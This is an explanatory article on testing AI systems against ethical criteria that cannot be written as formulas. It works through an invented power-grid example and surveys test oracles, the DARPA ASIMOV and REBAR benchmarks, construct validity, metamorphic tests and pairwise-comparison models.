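# Evaluating AI systems on several objectives when the ethical criteria cannot be written as formulas

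## Testing a system against a criterion nobody can write as a formula

Engineers usually evaluate an AI system on more than one objective. For a system that proposes plans for a power grid, two of the objectives are low cost and reliable supply, and a program can compute both from a simulation of each plan. Another might be that the plan treats a rural district acceptably. People can often tell whether a plan does this, but they cannot write down the rule they apply. As MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* points out, a distribution strategy may keep costs low and voltages stable but still leave disadvantaged neighbourhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones. A small body of research, rooted in software testing and the statistics of human preference, tries to evaluate systems on both kinds of objective together.

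### The four-plan example

Suppose that a planning system has produced four plans for one region. The plans and all their figures are invented.

| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Demand served (%) | Rural outages (hours a year) | Inferred acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 99.2 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 58 | 99.4 | 12 | 0.4 |
| C | 70 | 99.3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 35 | 97.0 | 20 | 0 |

Cost, demand served and rural outage hours are *objective metrics*, meaning that a fixed rule computes each one from the results of a simulation. A plan's three numbers form its *outcome vector*, which is (58, 99.4, 12) for plan B. Each outcome vector is for one *scenario*, a test situation that the tester describes by settings such as peak demand or the number of lines out of service. The same plans would have different outcome vectors in another scenario.

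Acceptable treatment of the rural district is an *unspecified criterion*, an ethical standard that people can apply to cases even though it has no agreed formula. The last column of the table therefore comes from a different source than the rest. In the example, a *judge* looked at outcome vectors two at a time and said which was better. Each answer is a *pairwise comparison*. Fitting a statistical model to these answers gave each plan a number that would account for them, called a *latent utility* because nobody observes it. The scale runs from 0 for the least acceptable of the four plans to 1 for the most acceptable. The judge may be a person or a *language-model judge*, a language model instructed to judge in place of a person or group.

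Acceptability does not rise in proportion to the hours spared. Each step spares the district eight hours a year, but acceptability rises by 0.4 from A to B and by 0.6 from B to C.

Without the rural figures, a tester would discard plan C, because plan B costs $12 million less and serves slightly more demand. An option is *non-dominated* when no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Plan C is non-dominated only if the criteria include rural outages or acceptability. A tester may also set a *limit*, a level that a system must meet on a criterion, regardless of its other merits. A limit of 99 percent of demand served would exclude plan D, however cheap it is.

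### Why the formula is missing

Four different obstacles can keep people from writing their criterion as a formula, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One obstacle is that the criteria use open-ended words. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe terms such as "helpful", "safe" and "fair" as open-textured, meaning that they have no fixed boundaries across domains. Being helpful may mean granting a request in a creative task and redirecting the user in a dangerous one. "Acceptable" is equally open-ended. A tester can define it as, say, at most ten outage hours a year, but that is a new standard and may produce different results from the old one. A year with severe storms and eleven outage hours would fail the new standard, though residents might still find it acceptable.

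People also disagree about what is ethical. The rural community and the data centre in the MIT News article may both want cheap and reliable power but have very different ethical priorities. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such differences as noise, since they may come from expertise, culture or a legitimate conflict of norms, and averaging the labels discards that information. Software testing has a smaller version of this problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that a program has one true standard of correctness, because one engineer's or user's standard may differ from another's. For practical purposes, it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the code change. That convention works because someone is responsible for each code change, whereas nobody has the same responsibility for deciding what a grid owes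 a rural district. In the Moment, another programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a response to this kind of disagreement.

Context makes a criterion hard to specify, even for a single judge with a settled vocabulary. Twelve hours without power during one January night are worse than twelve scattered hours in May, and worse still if the local clinic has no generator. Judges notice such circumstances when a case contains them, but few could list them all beforehand. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a similar problem in testing AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Whether an agent's response is acceptable may depend on its phrasing, the intermediate reasoning, and whether the user is a product manager or a technical lead. Fuller descriptions of each case help, but they take more of the judges' time and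 would not settle a dispute between the rural community and the data centre.

Finally, people may not yet have a criterion to discover. A resident who has never weighed eight hours of outages against $12 million may form a view only when asked, and the wording of the question or the previous case may influence it. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for selecting scenarios for such tests, assumes that each user has a fixed but unknown criterion and reports it truthfully. The assumption of a fixed criterion comes from earlier work on pairwise comparisons. The paper's model allows for random error in the answers but not for a criterion that changes. If views form during the test, an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be the better answer, but the model will treat it as a mistake.

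All four obstacles differ from a problem that often occurs alongside them, in which several exact formulas exist but no system can satisfy them all. Fairness is the usual example. Zhou and colleagues note that formal fairness criteria can be incompatible under realistic conditions. Suppose a tool flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and it is used on two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In the first group 500 people will default, and in the second 200 will. In both groups the tool catches 80 percent of the future defaulters, and 80 percent of its flags are right. In the first group it therefore flags 400 defaulters and 100 of the 500 people who would have repaid, or 20 percent. In the second it flags 160 defaulters and 40 of the 800 people who would have repaid, or 5 percent. Whenever the groups' default rates differ and some flags are wrong, a tool with equal catch rates and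 equally accurate flags in both groups will have unequal false alarm rates.

The grid has a milder conflict of this kind. "Serve the largest share of demand" selects plan B, and "keep rural outages as short as possible" selects plan C. A program can apply either rule without a judge, but it cannot choose between them, and people who try to choose may again face an unspecified criterion. In other settings, a fairness formula raises no ethical question. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a scheduler that divides a processor's time among programs, which is fair in the technical sense if no program is left waiting indefinitely.

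### The test oracle problem

Software testers had to judge outputs without a formula for correctness long before they had AI systems to test. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the *oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. The oracle is easy to supply for a program that recognises leap years. Given the year 1900, the program should answer no, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and the difficulty of judging the output reliably without them is called the *test oracle problem*.

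*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if not. It may return nothing for some records. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. The survey judges oracles against an ideal one, the ground truth *G*, which always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if it accepts only behaviour that *G* accepts (*D* implies *G*) and complete if it accepts all the behaviour that *G* accepts (*G* implies *D*).

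An ethical criterion may have no single *G*. The leap-year program has a *G* that everybody knows, and a simulation of tomorrow's weather has one that the tester must wait for. It is doubtful that the treatment of the rural district has a single *G*, so nobody can establish that a judge's verdicts are sound. Barr and colleagues allow for the philosophical position that correctness just is a subjective human assessment, in which case a human oracle can be both sound and complete. This removes the problem for one judge, but the problem returns when a second judge disagrees with the first.

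One partial substitute for an oracle is the metamorphic relation, which compares two related runs and needs no known right answer. In the grid example, if two plans differ only in rural outage hours, the plan with more hours should not be judged more acceptable, and a judge who says otherwise has probably misread the case. But such relations cannot settle the choice between B and C, which also differ in cost and in demand served. Barr and colleagues write that when every substitute falls short, the last source of a verdict is a person, who may know of informal expectations, norms and local facts. Of the 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, only 56, about 8 percent, dealt with the lack of an automated oracle.

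Language models make verdicts easier to produce but no easier to defend. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles for software or act as oracles themselves, and just over half of these studies reach a verdict without a specification of what the software should do. They test a verdict by asking what one would point to in defending it. "A language model judged it" describes where the verdict came from but gives no reason to trust it. A defence of a verdict on plan C's treatment of the rural district has to rest on the judgement of the people concerned, or of someone entitled to speak for them.

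Sifakis similarly argues that when a tester must decide whether an answer is biased or fair, "the test oracle itself is not objectively defined". Sifakis ties this problem mainly to systems that work with language or sensory data, and counts controllers that turn numbers into numbers among the systems a tester can check against a mathematical rule. But the grid planner has the same problem even though its inputs and outputs are all numerical, because the difficulty comes from the criterion and not from the type of output. A tester can check the planner's costs just as Sifakis describes, but still has no oracle for acceptable treatment.

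### The formal statement

Parashar and colleagues turn the problem into one of estimation. In slightly simplified notation, the system under test is a *black box* *S*, which the tester can run without knowing how it works inside. The tester picks a scenario *x* from a set of possible scenarios, runs the system and observes an outcome vector

*y* = *S*(*x*),

possibly with some random error. An unknown function *u* assigns to every outcome vector a number, its ethical acceptability. The task is to learn *u*(*S*(*x*)), the acceptability of what the system does in each scenario, within a fixed budget, since every run costs money and every judgement takes somebody's time.

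The tester can observe *S* at work but can learn about *u* only by asking judges. Because *u* takes *y*, not *x*, as its argument, judges assess what happens to the district and need not understand the technical settings behind it. They compare outcomes rather than report values of *u*. If a judge sees the outcome vectors of B and C and prefers C, that preference is evidence that *u*(70, 99.3, 4) is greater than *u*(58, 99.4, 12). Each judge may have a different *u*, and the formal statement does not specify how to merge them.

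Besides truthful judges with a fixed criterion, Parashar and colleagues assume that the system stays the same during the test and that the tester knows the range of scenarios and the complete set of objective metrics beforehand. A tester can easily violate the assumption about metrics without noticing. Because *u* depends on *y* alone, two outcomes with the same metrics must get the same acceptability, even if a judge sees a difference between them. If the tester leaves rural outage hours out of *y*, a judge who prefers C to B appears to want a plan that costs more and delivers less.

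Any evaluation of this type has to get through the same steps, though different methods arrange them differently:

1. Choose the metrics through which the criterion will become visible.
2. Choose the scenarios.
3. Run the system in them and record the outcome vectors.
4. Obtain judgements on the outcomes, from people or from a language-model judge.
5. Infer from those judgements how acceptable other outcomes would be.
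6. Set acceptability beside cost and reliability and reach a verdict on the system.

When tests take a lot of resources to run, testers replace some of them with a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes few resources to run and predicts both the result of a test and how uncertain that prediction is. Mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones. For example, if the tester forgets a metric at the start, collecting more judgements later won't make up for it.

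Approaches differ most in where they place human judgement. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) consider military simulations with too many scenarios for people to judge every choice. In their approach, people approve the ethical metrics before the simulation and choose among a few final options after it, but make no decisions while it runs. They assume that somebody has already found acceptable metrics, and they leave any principle without a metric to the commander's final choice. The test yields no evidence about such a principle, so the commander has to deal with the oracle problem without help.

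### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA took up this problem for autonomous weapons in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals issued in January of that year. The call asked for quantitative benchmarks of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The programme does not build weapons or the software that controls them. It was planned in two twelve-month phases. Contractors were to break each of the US Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) into quantities that a test can observe, and to consider reporting the results as readiness levels, like those engineers use for the maturity of a technology. The call also required access to the internal steps of the systems under test.

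The call's numerical targets show how hard it is to avoid the oracle problem. *Coverage* is the share of situations that a benchmark can assess, with a target of 80 percent in the first phase and 95 percent in the second. *Repeatability*, with targets of 68 and 95 percent, is defined as the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct readiness level, but determining the correct level requires an oracle. The call's worked example instead measures consistency, giving a repeatability of 60 percent if 30 of 50 similar situations receive the same score. A benchmark could score perfectly on that measure and be consistently wrong. The call also provides for an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications, which reviews the systems' ethical performance from a human point of view, but none of the numerical targets measures agreement with the group.

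In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", but expected the work to at least bring the field closer to consensus and to essential benchmarks.

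Two later publications suggest how much the approaches differ. Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology jointly lead their team. SEED-SET comes from the same two institutions and had some DARPA funding, so the method probably grew out of the contract. It learns the criterion from comparisons instead of writing it down. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same five principles into 135 observable quantities and sets a pass mark for each. Its team includes Kitware staff and also had DARPA funding. They concede that such a breakdown can be subjective and ambiguous, and that it may vary with how the system is used.

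## Turning an ethical criterion into observable outcomes

Before anyone can judge the four plans, a tester has to decide what the simulation will record about them. The example describes the rural district only by its outage hours per year. If residents care about something that outage hours do not capture, the results will not show it. Social scientists have faced the same difficulty for more than fifty years with concepts such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can measure directly and whose meaning people dispute.

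### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science to the evaluation of generative AI, and it fits a grid planner equally well. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition from that range. It includes the observable quantities that reflect the concept, called *indicators*, and a rule for combining them.
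- The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that give each indicator a value, such as guidelines for human annotators or a script that reads a simulation's log.
- The *measurements* are the resulting scores, which the tester then has to check against the concept.

The background concept behind "fair to the rural district" is broad. Residents may mean that they should lose power no more often than the city does, that crews should repair their lines as quickly as the city's, or that people who would be in danger without power should come first. They may also mean that somebody should have consulted them before drawing up the plan, which a simulation of the grid cannot show.

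A tester might define a plan as fair to the rural district if households there do not go without power for much longer than households in the city. The indicators are then the outage hours in each place, and the tester still has to set a number for "much longer". The four-plan example is simpler and uses only the rural hours.

The instruments involve more choices. Suppose a ten-hour outage affects a fifth of the district's homes. A script that counts every hour in which any home lacks power records ten hours, while a script that averages over all homes records two. Both fit the phrase "rural outage hours". Somebody has to choose between them before the plans can have scores like those in the example.

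Wallach and colleagues want to keep the definition separate from the instruments, mainly so that more people can take part in the debate. A resident can object to a written definition more easily than to a script. In their example, researchers measuring text that demeans social groups might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals. Members of those groups might then point out a pattern the researchers missed, such as calling disabled people "inspirational".

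In machine learning, they write, researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, received only a general definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) still describes a systematic lack of evidence that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and calls many of them largely useless for that reason. Parashar and colleagues let ethical concerns from earlier publications guide their choice of observable quantities, which is better than guessing but does not replace asking the people who live with the outcomes.

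### Checking the score against the concept

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the abstract concept, or construct, it is meant to capture. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use "criterion" only for something a tester can measure directly, such as outage hours. In their terms, an unspecified criterion such as acceptable treatment is a construct.

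They also hold that validity depends on the claim based on a measurement as well as on the measurement itself. Plan B's 12 outage hours are good evidence that the district has fewer outage hours under B than under A, but much weaker evidence that B treats the district fairly. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured.

Voltage illustrates how wide the gap can be. Voltage tends to sag towards the end of long rural lines, which dims lights and strains motors, so similar voltages everywhere can reasonably count as a kind of fairness. Suppose that a tester takes the difference between the highest and lowest voltage on the grid, as a percentage of the normal voltage, and averages it over the 8,760 hours of a year. A smaller average counts as fairer. Now take one plan with 20 rural outage hours and a difference of 2 percent the rest of the time, and another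 with 4 outage hours and a difference of 3 percent. During an outage the district's voltage is zero, so the difference is 100 percent. The averages are

(8,740 × 2 + 20 × 100) / 8,760 ≈ 2.2 percent and (8,756 × 3 + 4 × 100) / 8,760 ≈ 3.0 percent.

The first plan looks fairer, even though it leaves the district without power for five times as long. The result is worse if the script ignores places without power, because the planner can then improve its score by disconnecting a line whose voltage sags.

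Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Applied to voltage uniformity, they give the following questions.

| Kind of validity | Question for voltage uniformity |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a reasonable measure of fairness? |
| Content | Does it cover the main things residents mean by fairness? |
| Convergent | Does it rank plans much as an already validated measure of fairness does? |
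| Discriminant | Does it differ enough from measures of other things, such as general power quality? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts, such as complaints from the district? |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know, such as which district fared worst last winter? |
| Consequential | What will the operator do differently once the measure is in use? |

An engineer would probably say the measure has face validity. But it has poor content validity because the outages barely affect it, and an operator that wants a good score may buy voltage regulators when the district needs repair crews.

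Researchers seldom collect this evidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) gathered 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, nearly half of them measures of fairness. They found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm users experienced. Only 213 of the measures, about 27 percent, came with an explicit standard for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a standard discussed where the threshold should lie. A poorly chosen threshold can undermine an accurate measurement. Even if the outage hours are exactly right, a limit of 15 hours supports the wrong verdict on plan B if residents would tolerate no more than 10.

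Researchers also disagree about how to establish validity, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets out the dispute for language models. On the *nomological* account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and researchers test a measure by checking whether its scores correlate with other measures as those relations predict. On the *inferential* account, from Messick and Kane, researchers instead examine the evidence and assumptions that link a score to a particular interpretation and use. The paper favors the nomological account for capabilities such as reasoning. Fairness to a rural district has no established set of relations to test against, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that this is true of AI concepts in general. A tester will therefore probably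 rely on the inferential account and justify each use of the outage figures separately.

### The cost of an omitted outcome

A short proof shows how much an omitted indicator damages an evaluation. Suppose acceptability depends on the outcome vector *y* and on a fact *v* that the tester did not record, so its true value is *u*(*y*, *v*). Two versions of plan B both have the outcome vector (58, 99.4, 12). In one, the outages affect only homes that can manage without power. In the other, they cut power to homes where somebody depends on a ventilator. Let the acceptability be 0.5 for the first version and 0 for the second, the same as plan A's.

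If the tester computes a score *f*(*y*) from *y* alone, both versions get the same score because they have the same *y*. That score must be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference between *u*(*y*, *v*₁) and *u*(*y*, *v*₂).

The best single number depends on how common each version is. Write *m*(*y*) for the average of *u*(*y*, *v*) over all the cases that share the outcome vector *y*. The average squared error of any score then splits into two parts:

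average of (*u*(*y*, *v*) − *f*(*y*))² = variance of *u*(*y*, *v*) + (*m*(*y*) − *f*(*y*))².

There is no cross term, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. The tester can influence only the last part, which is zero when *f*(*y*) equals *m*(*y*). At best, then, a score based on *y* recovers the average over *v*, and the variance remains as an error. If the outages miss the homes with ventilators in four cases out of five, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Plan B in the four-plan example has the same acceptability, so its 0.4 could be the average for a plan that is tolerable in most cases and dangerous in the rest.

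Comparisons may not even show which plan is better on average. Suppose a fifth plan has an acceptability of 0.45 whichever homes lose power. It is better than plan B on average, but a judge who knows which homes are affected and compares the plans case by case will prefer B four times out of five, because B's acceptability in those cases is 0.5. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a standard method of fitting latent utilities to such answers ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The method would rank B above the fifth plan because a count of wins does not reflect how badly B does in the remaining case, where somebody's ventilator stops.

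The damage grows if developers then use the incomplete score to improve the system. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses an optimiser that divides limited resources among several attributes when its objective includes only some of them. If increasing any included attribute always raises the objective and the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. A planner scored only on cost, demand served and total rural hours would eventually spend nothing on backup supply for homes with ventilators, because that money could improve one of those three measures.

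The proof also suggests a way to look for omissions. A tester can show judges pairs of cases that have the same outcome vector but different full descriptions. If the judges reliably prefer one case in a pair, the vector lacks something that matters to them, and their explanations may show what it is. Adding "outage hours at homes with medical equipment" as a fourth metric would distinguish the two versions of plan B. This method can only detect a missing fact if the full descriptions include it, so someone still has to think to mention the ventilators.

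### Tests that need no full definition

A tester who cannot define fairness can sometimes still recognise a clear violation. One way to do so is to use metamorphic relations between runs. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply them to cars that can no longer avoid a collision. They take four principles from sources that include the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of millions of people's choices in imagined crashes, and the guidelines of a German ethics commission on automated driving. They turn each principle into a relation:

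- If two scenarios differ only in a protected characteristic of the people involved, such as age or gender, the car should behave identically in both. In symbols, π(*s*₁) = π(*s*₂), where π(*s*) is the path that the car takes in scenario *s*.
- If a person and a pet are both in danger, the car should be less likely to hit the person.
- If one lane holds fewer people than the other and the people are otherwise alike, the casualties should not exceed the number in the emptier lane.
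- The car should be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them.

A program changes the relevant attribute of an existing scenario, runs both versions in a simulator and checks whether the relation holds. Only the rule on protected characteristics compares two runs. The other three restrict what the car may do within a single scene. Two of these involve probabilities, which would take repeated runs to estimate.

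Tang and colleagues tried the method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator, VIRES VTD, at speeds such as 100 km/h. With a woman ahead of the car and a girl in the left lane, the system tended to hit the girl instead of the woman. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. The paper presents these scenes as illustrations and gives no violation rates. The first scene alone doesn't show an age bias, because a car that tends to swerve left would also hit the girl. Rerunning it with the two people swapped would distinguish these explanations.

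The relations also depend on ethical choices. Moral Machine participants tended to favour sparing the young, but the German guidelines forbid any distinction by age, and Tang and colleagues follow the guidelines. They support the rule about lawbreakers partly with a survey in which 86 percent of respondents would hit a girl crossing at a red light to spare an elderly woman crossing at a green one, a choice many people would reject as a principle.

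A tester could change only the district's recorded average income in the grid example, keeping the lines, demand and weather the same. The outages should not change. This test would catch a planner that gives poorer places worse service because they are poor, but not one that neglects all long rural lines regardless of residents' income.

Another approach starts with a rough rule for passing or failing and lets people correct it. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023), Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a cycle in which a program generates test cases, runs the system and gives each result a verdict. Stakeholders then look at some of the results and point out verdicts they disagree with. A learning algorithm adjusts the rule to fit these counter-examples, and the cycle repeats until the stakeholders find no more. The system may still fail many tests at that point,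 but the stakeholders agree with the verdicts.

The paper's example is a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The car passes if the value of its action is within a small tolerance, say 0.25, of the value of the best available action. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid scraping another vehicle, it falls short by 0.5 and fails. If the only way to let the ambulance through is to run over a pedestrian, blocking it is the best available action, and the car passes. The values are only a starting point, and the paper also has templates for rules that score consequences or compare the system with an exemplary agent, a "robotic saint".

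For the grid, the first rule might be "at most 12 rural outage hours a year", which plans B and C pass. A resident who sees the version of B that cuts power to ventilators would reject the verdict, and the tester could then add a condition about medical equipment. Akintunde and colleagues report no experiments, and when the revisions stop depends on which cases people happen to see. Stakeholders may end up with different rules, which Akintunde and colleagues intend as material for negotiation, not as a way to settle disagreements.

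### REBAR

REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, is an attempt at a full definition. In May 2026 Diller and colleagues applied it to a simulated drone that searches an area for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They broke the Defense Department's five principles down into 43 key attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observables, which are quantities that the simulation records. For example, the attribute "object detection" includes the behaviour of detecting objects relevant to the task, which in turn includes the observable of detecting a specific vehicle. One item can count towards several items above it.

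A user describes a mission and a scenario in ordinary language. A language model converts the description into settings for the simulator, and another program varies the weather, visibility or number of bystanders. Each variation is rated from 0 to 100 for what Diller and colleagues call its *ethical difficulty*. For recognising vehicles, a table rates four factors: the time from solar noon, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. The lowest of the four ratings becomes the difficulty of the test, so that a success certifies the drone only for the least demanding part of what it faced. Five hours from noon, at an altitude of 3,000 metres, with fog at level 2 and rain at level 1, the difficulty is 20, because light rain has the lowest rating. But by the same table, a flight at noon through the heaviest rain and the thickest fog has a difficulty of only 10.

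The drone passes or fails each observable. To pass on vehicle recognition, it must detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which one is visible, with a detection confidence above 0.35. A pass earns the difficulty rating as a score, plus or minus a few points for the margin. A failure earns no score. Each item higher up receives the lowest score among the items below it that the drone passed, together with a "confidence", which is the share of items that it passed and not a statistical confidence level. Diller and colleagues give an example with three observables:

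| | Difficulties of the three observables | Failed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 30, 80, 50 | none | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | 30, 80, 50 | the one rated 30 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone did worse in the second run because it failed the easiest observable, yet its readiness score rose from 30 to 50. Diller and colleagues accept this because the confidence fell at the same time. Anyone who quotes the readiness score without the confidence could therefore rank a less reliable drone above a better one.

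For their demonstration, Diller and colleagues generated 215 simulated configurations, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well objects were concealed, and the density and proximity of civilians. The configurations covered 12 difficulty levels, eight of which appear in the published results. The drone recognised civilians, enemies and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even at low difficulty. The researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

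This finding is useful, and an average over the whole mission might have hidden it. Once the tables and thresholds are in place, a program can repeat the scoring exactly, but people had already used their judgement at almost every stage. They decided which attributes belong to "responsible" or "equitable", and that detection in half of the frames is enough. They also decided that every item counts equally towards the confidence, so failing to protect a bystander lowers it no more than failing to detect a truck, if both items are under the same heading. The difficulty ratings for vehicle recognition describe how hard a vehicle is to see, which is at most part of what makes a decision ethically difficult. The advice against deployment does not follow from any limit in the scoring rules.

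Diller and colleagues let users change the difficulty tables, and the explicit breakdown lets a critic point to the exact item in dispute. But the demonstration lacks the kind of check that Wallach and colleagues ask for. It does not compare the scores with the judgements of lawyers, soldiers or civilians, so it shows that REBAR can produce a score for ethical readiness but not that the score measures ethical readiness. The breakdown also takes a lot of expert labour, and a simulation cannot test some important things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

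### Is there anything to benchmark against?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system with. Moral realists believe such answers exist, and that a statement like "murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks. Some other philosophers hold that such statements only express attitudes, and others that they are all false. Researchers who score systems on ethics side with the realists, usually without noticing, and also assume that they know the answers.

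Surveys do not establish whether a system's choices are ethical. A system that agrees with most Moral Machine participants matches what those people said they would do, which does not show that anyone ought to do it. Moral dilemmas are an especially poor source of answers because philosophers design them to have no right answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers stop calling systems ethical and instead make claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". For a power grid, such a claim could be "Plan B meets the residents' association's standard of at most 12 outage hours in a year of ordinary weather". A moral realist and a moral sceptic can agree on whether that is true, and someone who finds 12 hours too many can challenge the standard without disputing the simulation.

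How much evidence such a claim needs depends on the standard the association has declared. Counting the hours is enough if the standard is the written rule. But if it is whatever the members find acceptable, the tester has to show that the outage hours track their judgements, and all the questions of construct validity apply again. A declared standard can also be a bad one. A utility could declare 100 outage hours acceptable and pass its own test every year, so a reader needs to know who chose the standard and whether the district had a say.

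In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that an evaluation should describe whose values a system expresses, without giving a verdict, and report a spread of results instead of one score. Johnson's benchmark compares a language model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey in different countries. On whether they would object to homosexual neighbours, for example, the model answered most like people in Russia and Vietnam and least like people in the Netherlands. Such a description avoids treating one group's values as correct. But a regulator who must approve or reject plan B still needs a standard, and the description can only help in choosing one.

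LaCroix and Luccioni also make an argument that declaring a standard does not answer. A system in use will eventually meet rare situations that no test included, and a rare ethical failure can be very harmful. They conclude that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if moral truths existed. But every kind of safety testing has this problem. It limits what testers can claim, but it does not make all their claims worthless. A tester who has run plan B through ordinary winters can report how it treats the district in those conditions, but not how it would treat the district in an ice storm that brings down every line into it at once.

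## Learning a criterion from comparisons between outcomes

When the standard is what residents find acceptable, the tester has to ask them. The tester can ask residents to score each plan out of ten. Alternatively, the tester can show them two plans, ask which treats the district better, and infer latent utilities from the answers. Studies of ethical criteria usually use these pairwise comparisons.

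### Comparing or scoring

People use scales differently. One resident may give plan B a 4 and plan C a 7, and another may give them a 6 and a 9, even though both think C is better by the same amount. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a scale.

Scores contain more information than comparisons, because comparisons can be derived from scores but not the reverse. As *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains, an estimate from comparisons derived from scores can never be more accurate than the best estimate from the scores. Asking for comparisons is therefore better only if people make fewer errors when they compare than when they score. In the paper's experiments on a variety of tasks, the error per answer was often significantly higher for scores.

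*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives formal conditions for whether comparisons or scores produce the more accurate estimate in the least favourable case. Let σ² be the variance of the error in a comparison and σ*c*² the variance of the error in a score. Comparisons are more accurate if σ*c*² is greater than σ² times a certain factor, and scores are more accurate if σ*c*² is less than σ² times a smaller factor. Both factors depend on σ and on the range of the true values. The conditions do not depend on the number of items or answers, so once a survey is large enough, making it larger favours neither method.

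*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested ratings against comparisons for judging how human-like computer-generated gestures look. Agreement between judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons, and judges finished each page about six seconds faster when comparing. But the two methods' results had a rank correlation of only about 0.45, so they often ranked the gestures differently. Higher agreement between judges does not establish which method was right, and the advantage may not extend to ethical judgements.

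The two kinds of question may measure different things. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic finding from psychology that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher score. A resident could do the same with B and C.

### A model of the answers

The usual model supposes that a judge senses the utility of each outcome with some error. For an outcome *y*, the judge senses *u*(*y*) + ε, where ε is a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation λ. The other outcome, *y*′, has an error of its own, and the judge picks whichever outcome seems better at that moment. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 λ, so the chance that the judge prefers *y* to *y*′ is

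Φ((*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*′)) / (√2 λ)).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. It is 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one. Statisticians call this a *probit* model. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), it is also known as the Thurstone–Mosteller law of comparative judgement, after work from 1927 and 1951. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies it to comparisons between vectors of objective values, which is how the judge in the four-plan example sees the plans. With λ = 0.5, the model gives these chances:

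| Comparison | Difference in utility | Difference divided by √2 λ | Chance of this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| C over B | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B over A | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| A over D | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

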